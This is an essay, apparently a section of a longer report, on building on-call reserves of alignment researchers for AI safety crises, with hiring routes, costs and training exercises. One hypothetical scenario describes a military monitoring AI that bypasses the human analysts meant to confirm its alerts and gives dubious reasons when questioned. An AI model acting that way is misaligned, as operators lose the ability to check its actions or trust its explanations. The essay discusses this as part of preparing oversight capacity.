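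Preparation helps proportionally more in shorter crises. A former fellow who had already signed a contract and passed the check could start on the first day. This would raise his contribution from 2.5 months of work to 2.9 in a six-month crisis, and from 0.7 to 1.1 in a three-month crisis. In a one-month crisis he would contribute only 0.05 months, or about one working day, so 40 such fellows would contribute two months of work in total.

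Reserve researchers would add more on simpler tasks. On the earlier figures, forty people who started comparing transcripts with a written checklist on the first day of a one-month crisis would add ten person-months of work. If they had to wait three weeks for contracts and checks, they would add almost nothing. For a crisis that short, the lab has to prepare both the people and the work in advance.

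### A plan for a government reserve

The most detailed proposal for a reserve of AI specialists concerns the American government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) examines how the government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks of a national security crisis involving AI. The team came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the fellowship organisation Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. Alignment researchers are in one of the eight groups of specialists the paper considers, alongside people who defend models from attack or trace contaminated data.

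They asked practitioners for plausible emergencies and kept the seven that could happen within two to five years, clearly involved the federal government and would require more AI expertise than the government has. In one, a military system for monitoring threats raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific. It bypasses the human analysts who should confirm its warnings, and gives dubious reasons when operators question it. The outside specialists find that months of learning from live data have changed the model. Their task would be much like that of an alignment team examining a strange new model, but with military commanders waiting for the answer.

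The team interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and searched public documents, to find out where suitable people work. They considered only American citizens, because much of the work would require a security clearance. They then compared the legal routes an agency could use to hire someone on who is eligible, how long hiring takes, who pays, what work the person may do and which conflicts of interest could arise.

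This method is better suited to finding legal obstacles than to measuring speed, because the times come from published averages and experts' estimates, and nobody tried to hire anyone under crisis conditions. According to the study's summary, even the faster routes routinely take three to six months. The detailed comparison gives shorter times for one of them, Schedule A, which is a set of exceptions to the normal hiring rules. It lists Schedule A as usually taking weeks or months, and conceivably only days.

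Each route also has limits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university or nonprofit lend staff to an agency and share the cost, but it excludes companies and independent researchers. An agency can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, but not to do work that its regular employees do. Schedule A allows a wider range of work, but the government must pay the full salary, and the version for critical needs allows at most 60 days in a year.

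O'Brien and colleagues found four obstacles that affect most of these routes:

- **Clearances take months and exclude non-citizens.** Agencies also differ in how they treat past drug use, and people who already hold a clearance can wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it.
- **Many specialists own shares in AI companies.** Federal employees commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that directly affects their own finances. People who serve no more than 130 days a year can become "special government employees", who face looser rules on outside pay, but this prohibition still applies to them.
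- **Agencies are bad at hiring AI specialists quickly.** Their recruiters may not know how to judge an AI researcher, and several agencies might compete for the same person. Badges, laptops and accounts normally take a few more weeks.
- **Employers want to keep their staff.** A crisis that makes the government want an expert may also make that expert more valuable at their usual job. A university or nonprofit that lends someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can end the arrangement at any time.

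The study makes six recommendations. Agencies should list the AI specialists they already employ, with their skills and clearances. The government should create a National AI Reserve Corps and contract more with outside experts. It should also obtain a new legal route for hiring specialists in a crisis, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies. It should speed up clearances and apply consistent rules on drug use. Finally, it should hire or train recruiters who understand AI.

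The team thinks only the Reserve Corps might be enough by itself. Its members would keep their usual jobs, get clearances before any crisis, and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would train together perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside large AI conferences that many would attend anyway. The White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could run it, but several researchers at frontier labs told the team they would be less willing to join a programme under Homeland Security.

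"Zero-hour" contracts are a simpler version of the same idea. The government vets and badges an expert in advance, and the expert keeps their normal job and bills it only for hours worked. Contractors also avoid most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees. Agencies could instead sign standing contracts with several companies and order specialists from them when needed. These contracts take months to set up, and each order then takes weeks. The slowest orders take up to two months, which is too long for a one-month crisis.

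The government has since taken up part of the idea. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that provides for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" (Gokmen, 2026, *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*). The White House described the reserve as one way to strengthen the supply of AI talent. That description could mean specialists on call or just another recruitment programme.

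### How well reserves answer a call

There seems to be no public account of a reserve of AI specialists being tested in an emergency, and the surge-capacity study doesn't describe one. One risk is that a reserve can lose its members before anyone needs them. Homeland Security began recruiting roughly 50 specialists for its DHS AI Corps in 2024, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, a number of them have since resigned or taken the Trump administration's offer to leave, though they were employees rather than reservists.

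Former officials also warned the study team that civilian reserves are particularly prone to poor coordination, because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. Members may not know who is in charge or what others expect them to do. The warning is plausible, but it rests on the officials' experience, not on a comparison between reserves that trained together and reserves that did not.

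A list of interested people also falls far short of a reserve, because some may be unavailable by the time a lab can hire them. Roughly 11,000 technologists have told the Tech Talent Project, which recruits for American governments, that they would be interested in public service. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, the project's director, Jennifer Anastasoff, asked public administrators whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. She said candidates often take other jobs while they wait for hiring and security checks.

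The closest thing to a call-up at a lab was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by three outsiders. They were so experienced that their success is weak evidence of what 40 recent fellows would achieve. OpenAI's later agreements with outside evaluators better show what a lab could gain by preparing, because settling the terms took more than twice as long as the whole investigation.

### What carries over to a lab

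A lab can ignore much of the government plan because it needs no new law to hire from a company, isn't bound by the federal pay ceiling and can usually do without clearances. Its own background checks take weeks, so it could vet a whole reserve in less time than the government needs for one typical clearance. It could easily adopt the plan's standby contracts, early vetting and joint exercises.

The government worries that a lab's employee might favour the lab while serving the public. A lab's reserve would create a conflict of interest for evaluators too. If a lab paid a METR researcher to remain on call, METR could hardly present that person as an independent reviewer of the lab's models. Evaluators should therefore stay off a lab's reserve list, or come only as a team under their own employer's terms, as Apollo's staff do at OpenAI.

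Employers' reluctance to release staff applies here almost unchanged. A nonprofit might agree in a quiet year to lend two researchers, then refuse when a dangerous model appears because it wants them to study that model itself. Governments and labs would also compete for the same people. The surge-capacity study identifies frontier labs, Redwood Research and METR as sources of expertise for the government, and a lab would look to some of the same nonprofits. Every reserve should ask its members what other commitments they have made, because a researcher who has signed up for a national corps and for two labs would be counted in three plans but could serve only one of them in a crisis.

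One of the study's main arguments is that the federal government can't afford to employ hundreds of AI specialists permanently at competitive salaries. This argument is much weaker for frontier labs, which already pay such salaries. They could employ most of the reserve all year if they had enough supervisors and wanted the people.

### A workable arrangement for one lab

Suppose a lab wants 40 people on call for up to three months at a time. The table lists what the lab would need. The costs are illustrative and assume that a staff researcher costs $500,000 a year with overheads, that reservists earn the equivalent of $350,000 a year while working, and that each contract needs $5,000 of legal work.

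| What the lab arranges | Yearly cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A named list with skills, work permits, notice periods and references, updated by two calls a year | $10,000 | Fewer than 30 of the 40 can confirm within a day that they could start within a week |
| Signed terms on pay, leave from their employer, confidentiality and publication | $200,000, mostly in the first year | An employer refuses to release someone, or a reservist wants to renegotiate |
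| A completed background check, repeated yearly | $20,000 | Someone can't log in on the first day |
| Twenty prepared tasks, with working code, instructions and examples of good answers | $190,000 | The code no longer runs, or people need help before they can begin |
| Sixteen assigned supervisors and a short briefing for each | $15,000, plus a quarter of their time for a month after a call | Reservists wait more than a day for an answer |
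| A two-day exercise once a year | $230,000 | Few people find a fault that the lab has planted |
| A written trigger and two people with authority to use it | Little, but about $1.2 million in pay for a month-long false alarm | The lab pauses work because it lacks reviewers and calls nobody |

If no one is called up, this costs about $665,000 in the first year. A $20,000 retainer for each person would add $800,000, for a total of roughly $1.5 million. No lab seems to have published what it would pay for a retainer, and $20,000 might be far too little for someone with a good job elsewhere.

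On the earlier figures, 40 former fellows need the equivalent of four full-time supervisors for the first month, or 16 people who can each spare a quarter of their time. The same number of strangers would need the equivalent of 40 full-time supervisors for three months. The lab therefore has a strong reason to fill its list with people who have already worked with the team, but even Anthropic may have too few available former fellows to do so, and most other labs probably have fewer. Tech Force, an American programme for hiring software engineers, faces a similar shortage of supervisors. *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*, by Jacobs, reports that the programme's corporate partners are to lend it roughly 100 experienced managers for about 1,000 recruits. A lab couldn't easily borrow alignment supervisors from its competitors, because those supervisors would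 need to see its unreleased models.

The terms, agreed before a crisis, should state which outside organisations a reservist may talk to, which subjects they must avoid, how they can report a safety concern, and whether they may join a competitor if they leave after three months. After the dismissals at OpenAI, many researchers would want these terms in writing. A reservist also needs their usual employer to promise to hold their job until they return. If the employer won't, the lab shouldn't count that person as part of its reserve.

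The tasks need to be useful for a model nobody has seen yet. A test for cheating in programming tasks can work on any model that writes code, and a guide to classifying transcripts can go out of date slowly. A package for studying a particular model's internals would soon stop working. Someone on the permanent team should run every package on each new model, which would also show whether any tests had become too easy.

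For the exercise, the lab could use a model organism with a planted flaw. The reservists would have two days to find the flaw, and half of them could receive a normal model to show how often they raise false alarms. The lab would learn how long people took to get started, how many needed help and whether they disagreed about the same evidence. It could also give the task to its AI agents. If the agents found the flaw more often and raised fewer false alarms, the lab would have good reason to shrink the reserve.

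The trigger for calling reservists in is the hardest part to write. A lab could call them when it has paused training or a release for safety reasons and has at least two weeks of work waiting that outsiders could do. That is easier to observe than whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which Anthropic and METR disagreed about in 2026. The head of alignment should be able to make the call without asking a product manager. Judging by the pauses of 2026, this rule might have applied up to twice each at Anthropic and OpenAI. Two three-month calls would have kept reservists at a lab for half the year.

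### What it costs to keep a reserve at work

People on a retainer may drift away from alignment research. A funder could instead pay them to continue it full time, outside any lab. At MATS's autumn 2026 rates, a fellow receives a stipend of $5,000 and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. For 100 people, that comes to

100 × ($5,000 + $8,000) × 12 = $15.6 million a year,

before housing, meals, travel and staff.

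MATS's rates are for a ten-week fellowship, and few experienced researchers would accept $60,000 a year for long. At the higher rates Anthropic gives its own fellows, the same 100 people would cost about $38 million. Some would also refuse to join a lab in a crisis. If 25% to 60% joined, as the earlier estimate of the reserve assumed, the $15.6 million would provide 25 to 60 people, at a cost of $260,000 to $624,000 a year for each one who joined.

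That is expensive for a lab that only wants emergency staff, given that a junior engineer might start at around $350,000. But the funder would also get a year of alignment research from all 100 people, including those who would never work for a lab. The research would be open to everyone, and any lab could call on the researchers. A philanthropic or public funder therefore has a better reason to pay for the reserve than any single company, which would bear the whole cost and might see a competitor hire the best members.

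### Hiring the same people now

A lab could avoid most of the timetable by hiring before the crisis. The table compares three ways to have the same 40 former fellows available. The last column assumes that everyone comes when asked and has had time to settle in where the arrangement allows it.

| Arrangement | Cost to the lab per year | Work between crises | Work added in a one-month crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
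| On call, with a $20,000 retainer | About $1.5 million | Almost none | 2 months |
| One day a week at the lab | $2.8 million in pay | As much as about 5 experienced colleagues | Up to 24 months |
| Full-time jobs | $14 million in pay | As much as 24 experienced colleagues | 24 months |

Full-time staff cost $12.5 million more than a reserve, but they also work all year. If their ordinary work, minus the cost of supervising them, is worth more than that difference (about 89% of their pay), a lab should hire them now, even if it thinks a crisis is unlikely. They would also learn the code before a crisis, when supervisors have more time to teach them.

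The American government, which has more reason than a lab to want people on call, is also hiring early. Tech Force offers two-year jobs at $150,000 to $200,000, and more than 10,000 people had applied for about 1,000 places, according to Jacobs. Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026) reports that the Defense Department is planning its own version. But the government had also lost nearly 20,000 IT workers under the current administration, which left it with ordinary vacancies to fill, so its choice doesn't show that early hiring works better in an emergency.

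The one-day-a-week option in the table is probably a good one for some people. Over a year, it adds up to about ten weeks of full-time work, roughly what a returning fellow needs to reach a steady output. However, people forget things from one week to the next, and the lab has to keep 40 more accounts open for people who spend most of their time elsewhere. An employer who tolerates one day a week may still refuse to release someone for three months. The arrangement suits independent researchers and PhD students better than the staff of a small nonprofit.

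Early hiring has drawbacks. It takes people from outside organisations permanently, whereas a call-up takes them for a few months. The lab may move them to product work before the crisis arrives. The lab also has to guess which skills it will need, while a longer on-call list could include specialists in subjects that may never come up. Some of the most useful people would turn down a permanent job at any frontier lab but might come for three months if they thought a model was dangerous.

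For the others, a lab that prefers a retainer to a job offer should be able to explain why. If it doesn't think a former fellow is good enough to employ, it shouldn't rely on that person's judgement in an emergency, although it could still ask them to review transcripts. If it has too few supervisors, the shortage will be worse in a crisis, and it could start by training a few recent hires to supervise.
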